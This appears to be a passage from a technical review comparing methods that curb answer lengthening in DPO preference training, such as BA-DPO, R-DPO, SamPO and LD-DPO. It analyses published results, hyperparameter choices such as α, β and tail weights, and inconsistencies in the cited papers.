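Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model and every θ at zero. It can fit the annotators' shared preference for length by changing either θ or the policy, and the loss is the same either way. In practice, θ captures much of this preference, with a separate learning rate of 0.01, compared with 0.0000005 for the 0.5B policy. Ideally, the policy then has the attribute as often as the reference model does.

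The outcome therefore depends on how fast the two learn relative to each other. In a test with name signatures as the attribute, Ferrara and colleagues raised the policy's learning rate fourfold. θ ended at almost the same value, but the policy learned more of the bias.

The reference model isn't a neutral starting point for length, either. Ferrara and colleagues fine-tuned it on the answers that most annotators chose, which tend to be the longer ones on MultiPref. The reference model has probably already learned some of the annotators' preference, and BA-DPO does not remove what it learned.

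The alternative is to state a target rate t for the attribute. If the reference model's rate is p, the reward has to shift by

c = β · [log(t/(1 − t)) − log(p/(1 − p))]

For example, a developer may want half of the names a model signs to be women's names. Ferrara and colleagues see no comparable fair value for length, because a longer answer is sometimes better, and they consider the reference model the only sensible anchor. A developer with a token budget could still set a target, but the correction would then depend on the budget rather than on an estimate of the annotators' bias. Ferrara and colleagues also suggest collecting a small set of judgments from annotators known to be unbiased. These annotators' θ would be zero, which would determine c for everyone else.

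### The learned value on MultiPref

With the 0.5B model, the pooled parameter reached 0.77 to 0.81 when it started from zero, and the shared mean reached 0.67 to 0.72. With an 8B Llama model, the learned value was 0.69 to 0.71. All of these are below the offline estimate of 0.99, which corresponds to odds of 2.7 to 1 in favour of the longer answer. The learned values correspond to odds between roughly 2 to 1 and 2.2 to 1.

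Ferrara and colleagues explain that the offline estimate counts every win by the longer answer as bias, whereas in joint training the policy can fit some of those wins using the content of the answers. In one control, they started the pooled parameter at 0.99 and it fell to 0.84, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that training ended before θ had finished rising.

But the difference of 0.2 to 0.3 doesn't measure how much better the long answers were, because the policy may have learned some of the bias. By the theorem, that bias and a real difference in quality can't be separated using the votes. BA-DPO's models still lengthened their answers by about half as much as DPO's did, which could come from either.

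The dataset with artificial biases shows that a learned value can be far from the true one. Its annotators had an average bias of 1.00 towards women's names, which had nothing to do with quality, but the pooled parameter reached only 0.68 in the run for which Ferrara and colleagues report it. The offline estimate was also low, at 0.71, because real differences in quality added noise to the votes.

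The starting value also seems to matter. The pooled run that started at 0.99 removed 62% of the lengthening, compared with 51% from zero. That gap is almost 10 tokens, while the three runs from zero varied by only about 1 token. Ferrara and colleagues nevertheless call the policies from the two starting points indistinguishable. The evidence for a difference is weak, because there was only one run from 0.99 and the shared-mean version showed hardly any difference (56% against 54%).

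### Other ways to set the coefficient

Other adaptive methods set the missing constant by a rule. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a DPO-trained model scores its own answers by their implicit reward minus α times their length, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the chosen and rejected answers for the next round of training. The method picks the α that brings the average lengths of the chosen and rejected answers closest together, so it needs no separate training run for each candidate α. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) extends the rule to several languages, with a separate α for each.

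According to the rough calculation in the first section, pairs without a length gap should cause no lengthening. But the rule, like BA-DPO's offline estimate, counts any real advantage of longer answers as bias. Equal length isn't always the right target either. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) points out that always choosing the shorter answer is correct 60% of the time on RewardBench, a test set for reward models. It also found that a fixed length penalty did nothing for most DPO-based reward models because their implicit rewards were so large. A suitable α therefore depends on the scale of the rewards as well as the lengths in the data.

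*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses a separate model to learn the relation between length and reward. Every eight steps, it switches between training this model and training the reward model to give scores uncorrelated with the separate model's predictions. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) adds a debiasing loss directly to DPO, but the developer still has to choose the loss's weight.

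*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) computes its coefficient by counting pairs. It targets a style difference that all pairs share, and reverses the training direction on pairs that differ only in style. If a share p of the pairs also differ in factual accuracy, the reversed pairs get the weight p/(1 − p), which makes the two style gradients cancel at the start of training. The method has to leave the end-of-sequence token out of the log-probability sums, because otherwise the reversed pairs make chosen answers less likely to end and the model repeats itself endlessly. This supports the earlier argument that DPO can change length through the probability of stopping.

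*AdaDPO* (2026) scales the margin with an adaptive coefficient meant to balance the gradients. Although it has no length term, models trained with it gave shorter answers on AlpacaEval 2 than models trained with DPO in 12 of 16 combinations of learning rate and β.

Constrained training sets the penalty coefficient using a stated limit. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), the limit applies to harmfulness, and the coefficient rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls once it is below. *LACONIC* (2026) applies this idea to length in reinforcement learning, with a token budget as the limit. With a fixed coefficient, small values barely shortened the answers and large ones reduced accuracy. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025), also on reinforcement learning, raises the length penalty while accuracy stays at or above a reference level and lowers it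 when accuracy falls below that level.

*λ-GRPO* (2025) is closer to BA-DPO because it trains a length exponent jointly with the model, starting from zero. It is also a reinforcement learning method, so the model generates answers throughout training and a penalty can adjust to their current length. Ordinary DPO trains on fixed pairs, so enforcing a token budget would require regularly sampling from the model.

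## How much lengthening does each method remove?

Papers on these methods usually state how much shorter a method's answers are than DPO's. Liu and colleagues, for example, say that LD-DPO reduces length by 10 to 40%. That figure depends on how much DPO lengthened the answers in the first place, as well as on how strongly the method acts. The share of lengthening removed separates the two:

share = (DPO's average length − the method's) / (DPO's average length − the starting model's)

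A method that removes 0% of the lengthening gives answers as long as DPO's, and one that removes 100% gives answers as long as the starting model's. Above 100%, the answers are shorter than the starting model's. A negative share means they are longer than DPO's.

### Shares and percentage cuts

Two results from Liu and colleagues show why the share of DPO's lengthening that a method removes is more informative than the percentage cut in answer length. On AlpacaEval 2, LD-DPO's answers for Llama2-13B-Chat were 7.8% shorter than DPO's (449 tokens against 487), and SamPO's answers for the Llama3-8B base model were 15% shorter (200 against 235). SamPO's percentage cut was about twice as large, but LD-DPO removed a larger share of the lengthening. DPO had added 35 tokens to the chat model's 452, and LD-DPO removed 38, or 109% of the increase. DPO had added 68 tokens to the base model's 167, and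 SamPO removed 35, or 51%.

The share is unreliable when DPO adds few tokens, because the denominator is then close to zero. If DPO shortens the answers, the denominator is negative and the share's sign flips. Qwen2-7B-Instruct's answers on MT-Bench shortened from 359 tokens to 321 with DPO and 303 with LD-DPO. The formula gives LD-DPO a share of −47%, even though its answers were the shortest.

The share of lengthening removed is also noisier when DPO added few tokens. Ferrara and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds, and their intervals imply that average length typically varied by 1 to 4 tokens between seeds. A 4-token change in a method's average shifts its share by 13 percentage points if DPO added 31 tokens, but by only 4 points if DPO added 110.

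A larger share is not always better. R-DPO can reach almost any share with a large enough penalty. Ferrara and colleagues report that with α = 0.02, their smaller R-DPO model's answers collapsed to 138 tokens, a share of about 257%. A single share for R-DPO or LD-DPO therefore depends on the chosen setting as much as on the method. SamPO has no such setting, so its shares are easier to interpret.

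### Six settings on AlpacaEval 2

Liu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, using three model families in two versions each. For the base version, they fine-tuned the pretrained model on UltraChat-200k, a set of conversations. The other version was the developer's own chat model. They then trained with each method for one pass on UltraFeedback, using β = 0.1 for all the methods in this table. The shares in brackets are calculated from their average answer lengths.

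| Starting model | Tokens before training | DPO | SamPO | R-DPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B base | 220 | 266 | 259 (15%) | 198 (148%) | 208 (126%) |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 452 | 487 | 484 (9%) | 461 (74%) | 449 (109%) |
| Llama3-8B base | 167 | 235 | 200 (51%) | 155 (118%) | 144 (134%) |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 326 | 393 | 368 (37%) | 318 (112%) | 308 (127%) |
| Qwen2-7B base | 173 | 204 | 187 (55%) | 168 (116%) | 155 (158%) |
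| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 373 | 437 | 399 (59%) | 365 (113%) | 356 (127%) |

SamPO removed 9 to 59% of the lengthening, R-DPO 74 to 148% and LD-DPO 109 to 158%. SamPO's answers were at least 19 tokens longer than R-DPO's and LD-DPO's in every row, a difference well beyond the variation between seeds that Ferrara and colleagues found. SimPO, which drops the reference model, removed 11 to 74%.

It is less certain whether R-DPO or LD-DPO removes more lengthening. LD-DPO's answers were shorter in five of the six settings, but only by 9 to 13 tokens, and R-DPO's were 10 tokens shorter in the sixth. Liu and colleagues tried ten values of α_LD for LD-DPO, their own method, but only one value of α, 0.05, for R-DPO. A slightly larger α would probably have made R-DPO's answers shorter than LD-DPO's.

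On MT-Bench, the order changes. Answers were 4 to 26 tokens shorter with R-DPO than with LD-DPO for all three base models, and 1 to 17 tokens longer for all three chat models. Excluding Qwen2-7B-Instruct, for which the share is not meaningful, R-DPO removed 52% to 210% of the lengthening, LD-DPO removed 86% to 176%, and SamPO removed −52% to 73%. The negative value comes from Llama2-13B-Chat, whose answers averaged 368 tokens under DPO and 390 under SamPO.

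These ranges are wide partly because DPO added only 21 or 22 tokens to the base models' answers on MT-Bench. But the share of lengthening removed also varies with the prompts when DPO adds more tokens. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, LD-DPO removed 127% of the lengthening on AlpacaEval 2, 112% on MT-Bench and 83% on Arena-Hard.

LD-DPO gave shorter answers than DPO in all six settings, and its length-controlled win rates were 1.9 to 5.3 points higher. R-DPO did clearly worse than DPO in one case, the Qwen2-7B base model, where it cut MT-Bench answers from DPO's 181 tokens to 137. The score fell from 6.73 to 6.16, below the starting model's 6.30.

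LD-DPO removed between 2 and 13 times as much lengthening as SamPO, although with any tail weight above 0 it balances the two answers' token counts less fully than SamPO does. A discount applied only to the trained model would explain the larger reduction, because it adds a hidden length penalty. In the running example, that penalty matched R-DPO's at α = 0.005, a value that removed most of the lengthening when Ferrara and colleagues used it on other data. Liu and colleagues' answer lengths are therefore another reason to suspect that they discounted only the trained model, though the lengths don't prove it.

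### Tulu2 and Llama 3 in the SamPO paper

Lu and colleagues compared SamPO with a wider set of alternatives, again on UltraFeedback and AlpacaEval 2. They call R-DPO "Length-normed DPO", although it doesn't divide by length. For Tulu2-13B, DPO raised the average response length from 262 to 372 tokens. This increase is larger than in any of Liu and colleagues' settings, so the share of it that each method removes is relatively stable.

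| Method | Tokens | Share of lengthening removed |
|---|---|---|
| R-DPO | 250 | 111% |
| DPO-SANorm (length averaging) | 283 | 81% |
| TDPO | 290 | 75% |
| DPO plus supervised fine-tuning | 308 | 58% |
| SimPO | 336 | 33% |
| SamPO | 339 | 30% |

In the SamPO paper's own experiment, SamPO removed the least lengthening, less than even two methods that don't target length. One, TDPO, limits how far the model can move from the reference model at each token. The other adds an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen answers to the DPO loss. Both keep the model closer to existing text, which could explain the shorter answers.

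The results depend somewhat on which DPO run is used as the baseline. Tulu2's developers published their own DPO version, whose answers averaged 382 tokens in the same test. Measured against that model, SamPO removed 36% of the lengthening and R-DPO removed 110%.

The share of lengthening that a method removes also depends on how long the model is trained. Lu and colleagues plotted answer length over three passes through the data and found that DPO's answers kept growing while SamPO's stayed stable, so SamPO's share should rise with more training. SamPO should therefore look better here than in the single pass that Liu and colleagues used, but its 30% falls in the middle of their range.

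Lu and colleagues also tried updating the reference model during training, which raised the average response length to 400 tokens for DPO and 347 for SamPO. The fair baseline for SamPO here is DPO with the same updates, and against it SamPO removes 38% of the lengthening.

For Llama3-8B-Instruct, DPO barely changed the average answer length, which was 421 tokens before training and 422 after. SamPO's answers averaged 375 tokens and R-DPO's 377, both about a tenth shorter than the starting model's. The formula gives shares of 4,700% and 4,500%, which are meaningless because DPO added only one token. There was almost no lengthening to remove, so SamPO did something other than correct DPO's verbosity, at least in this case. Both methods also had higher length-controlled win rates, at 32.0% for SamPO and 27.4% for R-DPO, against 23.2% for DPO.

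This result conflicts with the one from Liu and colleagues, who used the same public model, preference dataset and test questions. Their starting model averaged 326 tokens per answer instead of 421. Neither group had trained the model yet, so the difference must come from how they generated or counted the answers. DPO then added 67 tokens in one experiment and 1 in the other. SamPO ended at nearly the same length in both, but Liu and colleagues' 368 tokens were 42 more than their starting model's average, while the other experiment's 375 were 46 fewer.

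### Dialogues and summaries

Lu and colleagues also trained Pythia 2.8B on HH and TL;DR, the datasets Park and colleagues used for R-DPO. They don't report the starting model's length, so their results directly show only the change in length relative to DPO.

| Method | HH, tokens | Change from DPO | TL;DR, tokens | Change from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 250.1 | – | 53.8 | – |
| R-DPO | 246.3 | −2% | 47.3 | −12% |
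| SamPO | 113.0 | −55% | 69.5 | +29% |
| SamPO, updated reference model | 137.6 | −45% | 49.5 | −8% |

The starting model had been fine-tuned on the chosen answers, so its answers were probably about as long as those, which Park and colleagues measured at 79.6 tokens in HH and 37.9 in TL;DR. If we use these as the starting lengths, SamPO removed roughly 80% of the lengthening on HH but about doubled it on TL;DR, while R-DPO removed about 2% on HH and 40% on TL;DR.

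SamPO's result on HH is by far its best, and its win rate against the starting model was 83%, compared with 74% for DPO. But GPT-4's judging in this test did little to penalize answers that were too short. SimPO's answers averaged 15 tokens, and some were just "Sure!", yet they won 79% of their comparisons.

R-DPO's 2% on HH is suspicious because Park and colleagues found a large reduction with the same model and dataset. Lu and colleagues also report the same length, 246.28 tokens, for R-DPO and TDPO, whose win rates are 69% and 53%. Outputs from two different models are unlikely to match in length to the second decimal place, so one of the entries may be a copying error.

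On TL;DR, summaries averaged 69.5 tokens with SamPO and 53.8 with DPO. This difference may be specific to the run, because the order reversed when Lu and colleagues updated the reference model. The averages were then 49.5 tokens with SamPO and 66.7 with DPO. They don't report repeated runs, which would show how much the lengths vary by chance.

### Human judgments on MultiPref

Ferrara and colleagues ran the most carefully controlled comparison. For each method, they started from the same fine-tuned model, trained for 1,000 steps of 32 judgments (a little more than one pass through the data) and used the same code apart from the loss. They fully fine-tuned the 0.5B Qwen model but used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, for the 8B Llama model.

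They then sampled answers to 300 held-out prompts. For each seed, they calculated the share of the lengthening removed relative to the DPO run with the same seed, and they report averages with 95% intervals.

| Method | Tokens, 0.5B | Share removed, 0.5B | Accuracy gap, 0.5B | Tokens, 8B | Share removed, 8B | Accuracy gap, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 289 | – | – | 310 | – | – |
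| DPO | 385 | 0% | 12.6 | 378 | 0% | 9.5 |
| BA-DPO, pooled | 341 | 45 ± 10% | 1.9 | 344 | 50 ± 4% | 3.4 |
| BA-DPO, shared mean | 335 | 51 ± 8% | 0.1 | 347 | 46 ± 6% | 4.6 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 311 | 77 ± 10% | −4.0 | 317 | 89 ± 4% | −3.8 |
| SamPO | 421 | −38 ± 8% | 8.8 | 383 | −7 ± 9% | 6.1 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the lengthening at both model sizes, and R-DPO removed considerably more. The difference between BA-DPO's two versions is within the noise, and a different version removed more at each size.

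The small model's answers were 36 tokens longer on average with SamPO than with DPO. For the 8B model, the difference was under 5 tokens and could be due to chance. The small model's true gap is probably larger, because Ferrara and colleagues cut off every answer at 512 tokens, which lowers the average length for methods that produce long answers.

SamPO also produced longer answers than DPO in Lu and colleagues' own TL;DR run and for two of Liu and colleagues' chat models on MT-Bench. Three groups, including the one that invented SamPO, have observed this, which makes an implementation error less likely.

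As a check on noise, Ferrara and colleagues also trained with Group-DRO, which has no length correction and gives more weight to the annotators whose choices the model fits worst. Its shares were −6% and −5%.

### The accuracy gap and R-DPO's apparent overshoot

Ferrara and colleagues use the accuracy gap to test whether a model has learned the annotators' length bias. They rank the two answers in each held-out pair by implicit reward and count how often the ranking matches the annotator's choice. The gap is the accuracy on pairs that meet the 1.5 length threshold minus the accuracy on the remaining pairs, in percentage points. A model that has learned to favour long answers predicts these annotators' choices especially well when the lengths differ, so its gap is positive.

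DPO's gap was 12.6 points for the small model, and BA-DPO brought it close to zero. R-DPO's gap was about −4 points at both model sizes, with intervals that exclude zero. Ferrara and colleagues conclude that R-DPO reversed the bias instead of removing it, so it favors the shorter answer.

That conclusion assumes that a model without length bias would have a gap of zero. A simple example shows that it need not. Suppose that the longer answer is the better one in half of the pairs, that being better adds 1 to an answer's log-odds of winning, and that being much longer also adds 1. A model that ignores length and always ranks the better answer first will then match the annotators as follows:

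- When the lengths are similar, it matches 73% of their choices.
- When the longer answer is better, it matches 88%.
- When the shorter answer is better, it matches 50%, because the annotators' bias cancels the difference in quality.

The last two average 69%, so this unbiased model has a gap of −4 points, the same as R-DPO's. In real data, the neutral gap could be higher or lower. For example, it rises if answers of very different lengths also differ more in quality, because they are then easier to rank. R-DPO's negative gap therefore doesn't show that it prefers short answers, and BA-DPO's gap near zero could mean that some of the bias remains.

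The models' own answers don't suggest an inversion either. R-DPO's answers were still 22 tokens longer than the starting model's at 0.5B and 8 tokens longer at 8B. A better test would use pairs of equally good answers that differ only in length, since an unbiased model should then prefer the longer one half the time.

Ferrara and colleagues scored the answers with a reward model, but at 8B its ranking of the methods followed answer length almost exactly, so we can't use these quality scores to choose between R-DPO and BA-DPO.

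### Length-controlled DPO against an information-based method

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* compares R-DPO, which it calls length-controlled DPO, with its own method, DIR. DIR trains a small classifier to predict from the model's internal representations which answer in a pair is longer, and penalizes the model for encoding that information. The comparison uses one training pass over about 11,000 pairs meant to make models sound more human, and measures answer length on Arena-Hard.

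| Starting model | DPO | R-DPO | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, supervised fine-tuned | 437 | 407 (−6.7%) | 405 (−7.3%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 701 | 691 (−1.3%) | 685 (−2.3%) |

The figures in brackets are reductions in length relative to DPO, because the DPO results don't include the starting models' lengths. R-DPO's 6.7% reduction could be most of the lengthening DPO caused or a small part of it. The reductions for the instruction-tuned model are tiny, but DPO may not have lengthened that model's answers at all.

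DIR shortened answers by 3 and 7 tokens more than R-DPO for the two models. These differences are too small to rank the methods without repeated runs, and the paper doesn't report R-DPO's α. For the supervised fine-tuned model, DIR had a clear advantage in quality, averaging 56.3% across nine benchmarks, against 53.3% for both DPO and R-DPO. The paper prints DIR's average as 60.1%, which doesn't match the individual scores. Since DIR's answers were almost the same length as R-DPO's, its gain over R-DPO can't come from length.

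### How far the comparisons agree

Each group compared its method with baselines it set up itself. The table adds Park and colleagues' small Phi-2 experiment, from which the share of lengthening removed can also be calculated.

| Comparison | Method its authors proposed | R-DPO's α | Repeated runs | R-DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, Phi-2 | R-DPO | 0.05 | None reported | 29% | – |
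| Liu and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2 | LD-DPO | 0.05 for all models | None reported | 74 to 148% | 9 to 59% |
| Lu and colleagues, Tulu2-13B | SamPO | Chosen after a preliminary study | None for length | 111% | 30% |
| Ferrara and colleagues, MultiPref | BA-DPO | 0.005, after 0.02 caused a collapse | Three seeds | 77 and 89% | −38 and −7% |

The evidence that a method reduces lengthening is strongest for R-DPO. Three groups with competing methods, who had little reason to exaggerate its effect, each found that it removed most or all of the lengthening in the main experiments where that share is meaningful. They might have set the penalty too high, which would shorten answers at the expense of quality, but Ferrara and colleagues deliberately chose a mild penalty and still found that it removed 77% and 89% of the lengthening.

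Park and colleagues, who introduced R-DPO, report the lowest figure. They removed only 29% of the lengthening on MT-Bench, while Liu and colleagues removed at least 52% with the same α, β, learning rate and dataset, also in one pass. The 29% is imprecise because DPO had added just 24 tokens to Phi-2's answers, but noise of a few tokens wouldn't explain the whole difference. The same penalty evidently has different effects on different models or in different implementations.

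The low shares that competitors reported for SamPO are more credible because Lu and colleagues, who developed it, found just 30% with Tulu2-13B. SamPO can do more in some settings, as it did when it greatly reduced lengthening on HH and shortened Llama3-8B-Instruct's answers. But a developer can't count on either result, since SamPO sometimes makes answers longer than DPO does.

The figures for LD-DPO and BA-DPO each come only from the group that proposed the method. The BA-DPO figures are based on repeated runs, and the group reported that R-DPO removed more tokens than its own method. The LD-DPO figures cover more models and show a larger effect, but Liu and colleagues chose the tail weight for each model using results on the same benchmarks. None of these four experiments compares LD-DPO with BA-DPO.

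## What has to be tuned, and how sensitive are the results?

R-DPO needs a length coefficient and LD-DPO needs a tail weight. SamPO adds no settings. BA-DPO learns its shift, but the developer still chooses a length threshold and a learning rate for the bias parameter. All four methods also require the standard DPO settings, which are β, the model's learning rate and the number of training passes. These shared settings can matter as much as the method-specific ones. In one SamPO experiment, changing β alone shifted the average answer length by more than 100 tokens.

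### Values of α in published experiments

The values of α for R-DPO differ by a factor of 200.

| Experiment | α | β | α/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, HH | 0.005, 0.01 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.01 to 0.2 |
| Park and colleagues, TL;DR | 0.02, 0.05 (also printed as 0.2, 0.5) | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.04 to 1 |
| Park and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Lu and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
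| Lu and colleagues, HH | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Lu and colleagues, TL;DR | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Liu and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| *SimPO*, search range | 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | 0.5 to 100 |

Ferrara and colleagues used 0.005 on MultiPref after 0.02 made the answers collapse, and Liu, Zhou and colleagues used 0.02 in their repeated rounds.

The search range in the last row starts where most of the others stop. Its mildest combination, α = 0.05 with β = 0.1, is the one used by Liu and colleagues, who say they followed the *SimPO* setup. The range may go back to Park and colleagues, who print 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 in their text, but that 0.5 is almost certainly a misprint for 0.05. Two later papers that propose other preference losses, *AlphaDPO* (2024) and *ξ-DPO* (2026), copied the same four values for their R-DPO baselines. These values don't include the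 0.005 or 0.01 that worked elsewhere. *AlphaDPO* also prints the length term with a minus sign, so if its code matches the formula, its R-DPO baseline rewarded length.

### A starting value from the length differences

At the start of training, R-DPO weights a pair's gradient by σ(−α · length difference), where the length difference is the chosen answer's length minus the rejected answer's. The effect of α therefore depends on the typical size of that difference. Let d be the standard deviation of the difference across the dataset. With α = 1/d, a pair starts with a weight of 0.27 if its chosen answer is longer by d, and 0.73 if it is shorter by d. With α = 5/d, the weights are 0.007 and 0.993, so the first kind of pair contributes almost nothing to training. This suggests an α of at most 1/d for the first run.

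The rough calculation in the first section gives a floor. If annotators add a small reward c for each token, chosen answers exceed rejected ones by c · s² tokens, where s² is the variance of answer length on one prompt. The difference between two independent answers to that prompt has a variance of 2s², so

c ≈ 2 · (mean length gap) / d²

At the optimum, an α below c would leave some of the lengthening in place.

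Park and colleagues published length statistics that allow a check, but these give the spread of chosen and rejected lengths separately, so calculating d from them requires assuming that the two lengths in a pair are unrelated. They probably rise and fall together, which would make d smaller and both bounds higher.

| Dataset | Mean gap, tokens | d, tokens | Floor, 2 · gap / d² | Ceiling, 1/d | Values tried |
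|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 3.9 | 104 | 0.0007 | 0.010 | 0.005, 0.01 |
| TL;DR | 2.7 | 19 | 0.014 | 0.052 | 0.02, 0.05 |

All four values fall between the bounds, and the larger value on each dataset is almost exactly at the upper bound. Those experiments did not use the rule, so the agreement is some reason to trust it. The lower bound would be too low a setting, at least on HH, where models trained at α = 0.01 still wrote slightly longer answers than the starting model.

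The table also shows why a value of α doesn't carry over from one dataset to another. An α of 0.01 is at the ceiling on HH but below the floor on TL;DR, where the summaries are short and differ in length by few tokens. Lu and colleagues used 0.01 on both. On TL;DR, a typical difference of 19 tokens changes the starting weight only from 0.5 to 0.45 or 0.55, so their R-DPO baseline there was weak. On HH, the same value should have had a strong effect, so the 2% reduction they report is even harder to believe.

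A value of α tuned at one β doesn't carry over to another, because the optimal policy depends on α/β while the starting weights depend only on α. Halving both α and β keeps the penalty equally strong in the optimal policy, but it weakens the effect on the starting weights and may push α below c. A developer who changes β therefore has to measure answer lengths again.

On UltraFeedback, R-DPO removed a similar share of the lengthening at α = 0.01 (111%) and α = 0.05 (74 to 148%). The models and the number of passes differed, but saturation probably contributed to the similarity. At α = 0.01, a difference of 200 tokens already gives starting weights of 0.12 and 0.88, and no weight can exceed 1. Beyond that point, a larger α mainly prolongs the push towards short answers, because the log-ratios must offset a larger shift before the weights even out. A developer can therefore start at or below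 the ceiling, sample a few hundred answers after one pass, and double or halve α from there.

### β and the number of passes in SamPO

Lu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct with SamPO for one epoch at each of five values of β. Before this training, the model's answers averaged 421 tokens on AlpacaEval 2, and its length-controlled win rate was 22.9%.

| β | Tokens per answer | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Average of five benchmarks |
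|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 317 | 33.1 | 61.6 |
| 0.05 | 396 | 30.0 | 61.9 |
| 0.1 | 420 | 29.1 | 61.9 |
| 0.3 | 422 | 28.5 | 61.2 |
| 0.5 | 424 | 26.7 | 61.4 |

Most of the change comes below β = 0.1. The benchmark average stays above the starting model's 61.1 even when answers are shortest, so the short answers don't reflect a general collapse in performance. However, the score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 49.4 to 45.6 at β = 0.01.

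A smaller β made this model's answers shorter under SamPO, whereas Park and colleagues found that it made answers longer under DPO. Both results fit the usual meaning of β, since a small β lets the model move further from the reference in whichever direction the loss and the data favour. Lu and colleagues describe a larger β as more intensive training that lets the model explore more widely, but their answer lengths change least where β is largest. Although the gradient contains a factor of β, their optimizer, AdamW, largely cancels it.

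The number of training passes also matters. At β = 0.1, SamPO's answers averaged 420 tokens after a one-pass run and 375 after a separate three-pass run, so almost all of the shortening in the main comparison depended on the longer training. The two runs differ in learning rate even during the first pass, because the schedule spans the whole run. DPO's answers averaged 422 tokens after three passes, so longer training alone doesn't shorten this model's answers.

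Random seeds have a much smaller effect. Lu and colleagues trained the iterative version of SamPO, which updates the reference model during training, with three seeds. Average length was 377, 372 and 378 tokens, a range of 6 tokens, compared with 107 across values of β. The length-controlled win rate ranged from 34.0 to 35.1%. SamPO has no length coefficient to tune, but its answer lengths still depend heavily on other choices the developer makes.

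The choice of β also makes it harder to compare Lu and colleagues' two experiments with Pythia 2.8B, which used β = 0.05 on HH and β = 0.5 on TL;DR. Relative to DPO, SamPO shortened answers by 55% on HH and lengthened them by 29% on TL;DR. The tenfold difference in β could account for part of that contrast.

In losses that average over tokens, the best β should depend on the length of the training answers. Dividing by an answer's length L shrinks the margin, so a β of 2 acts roughly like 2/L in an ordinary loss, or 0.01 for answers of 200 tokens. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) reports such a shift in the best β for SimPO and attributes it to a difference in average length between its training set and the original one. It also reports that DPO's results varied more as β decreased, while length-normalized DPO varied relatively little. Lu and colleagues found that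 SimPO collapsed over three passes at β = 0.1, the wrong scale for an averaged loss, and they had to return to β = 2.5 and a single pass.

### The sweep over tail weights

Liu and colleagues tested tail weights (α_LD) from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, all at β = 0.1. A weight of 1.0 is ordinary DPO. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, lowering α_LD from 1.0 to 0.5 made answers much shorter (from 393 tokens to 308 on AlpacaEval 2), and lowering it further shortened them much less. Scores on both benchmarks rose as α_LD fell to 0.5, then dropped as it fell further.

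Liu and colleagues suggest that the results flatten where the discount has removed all of the preference for verbosity. Their formula doesn't predict such a point, because each equal reduction in α_LD removes the same amount of log-probability from the tail. The table illustrates this with the hypothetical dataset from the comparison of the methods, where every pair has one answer of 300 tokens and one of 100, and the longer one wins 60% of the time. It gives the upward push on tokens minus the downward push, both measured before the first update.

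| Tail weight α_LD | Discount on both models | Discount on the trained model only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | +20 | +20 |
| 0.75 | +15 | −3 |
| 0.5 | +10 | −13 |
| 0.25 | +5 | −11 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the discount applies to both the trained model and the reference model, the push towards length falls linearly. If it applies only to the trained model, the push drops steeply at first, levels off near 0.5 and then returns to zero, because the hidden penalty grows while the tail tokens it acts on lose weight. The observed lengths resemble the second column more. This is only a hint about the implementation, because the count covers only the first step of training and leaves out what the model learns from the shared part of the answers.

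Unlike α, the tail weight has no units, so it doesn't need rescaling when a dataset's answers get longer or shorter. We don't yet know whether the same value works on different data, since Liu and colleagues trained only on UltraFeedback. They encourage others to test the tail weight at other values of β. That test would be especially informative if the discount is one-sided, because the hidden penalty then grows in proportion to β.

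### Do stronger models need less correction?

The best tail weight was 0.3 for Llama2-13B-Chat, 0.5 for Llama3-8B-Instruct and 0.6 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Liu and colleagues subtract this weight from 1 to get a "length sensitivity coefficient" of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, respectively. They conclude that more capable models are less sensitive to length during DPO because such models learn more from the content of the extra text.

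Three models are weak evidence for that, since three values would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six. The order of the models is also uncertain, because Qwen2-7B-Instruct started ahead of Llama3-8B-Instruct on MT-Bench (7.95 against 7.36) but behind it on AlpacaEval 2 (34.1% against 38.3%). The best values for these two models are only one step apart in the sweep, and Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs. That leaves a contrast between one older model and two newer ones, which differ from it in much besides capability. The base models provide somewhat better evidence, since in all three families the best value was about 0.1 to 0.2 lower for the base version than for the stronger chat version.

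The bigger problem is what the coefficient measures. It records which discount gave the best benchmark scores, and a model could score best with a strong discount without being prone to lengthening. Liu and colleagues' own answer lengths measure the lengthening directly:

| Model | Coefficient | Lengthening under DPO, AlpacaEval 2 | Lengthening under DPO, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 0.7 | 8% | 4% |
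| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.5 | 21% | 19% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 0.4 | 17% | 8% |

The model that was supposed to be the most sensitive lengthened its answers the least on both benchmarks. A developer with a strong model therefore can't safely assume that DPO will lengthen the model's answers less, or that a mild discount will be enough.

### Unequal tuning of the baselines

Liu and colleagues tried ten tail weights for LD-DPO but only one α for R-DPO and one combination of settings for SimPO. They trained every method with the same learning rate, 0.0000005, although *SimPO* had reported that the best learning rate differs between methods and greatly affects benchmark scores. The experiments in *SimPO* searched four rates for each method separately.

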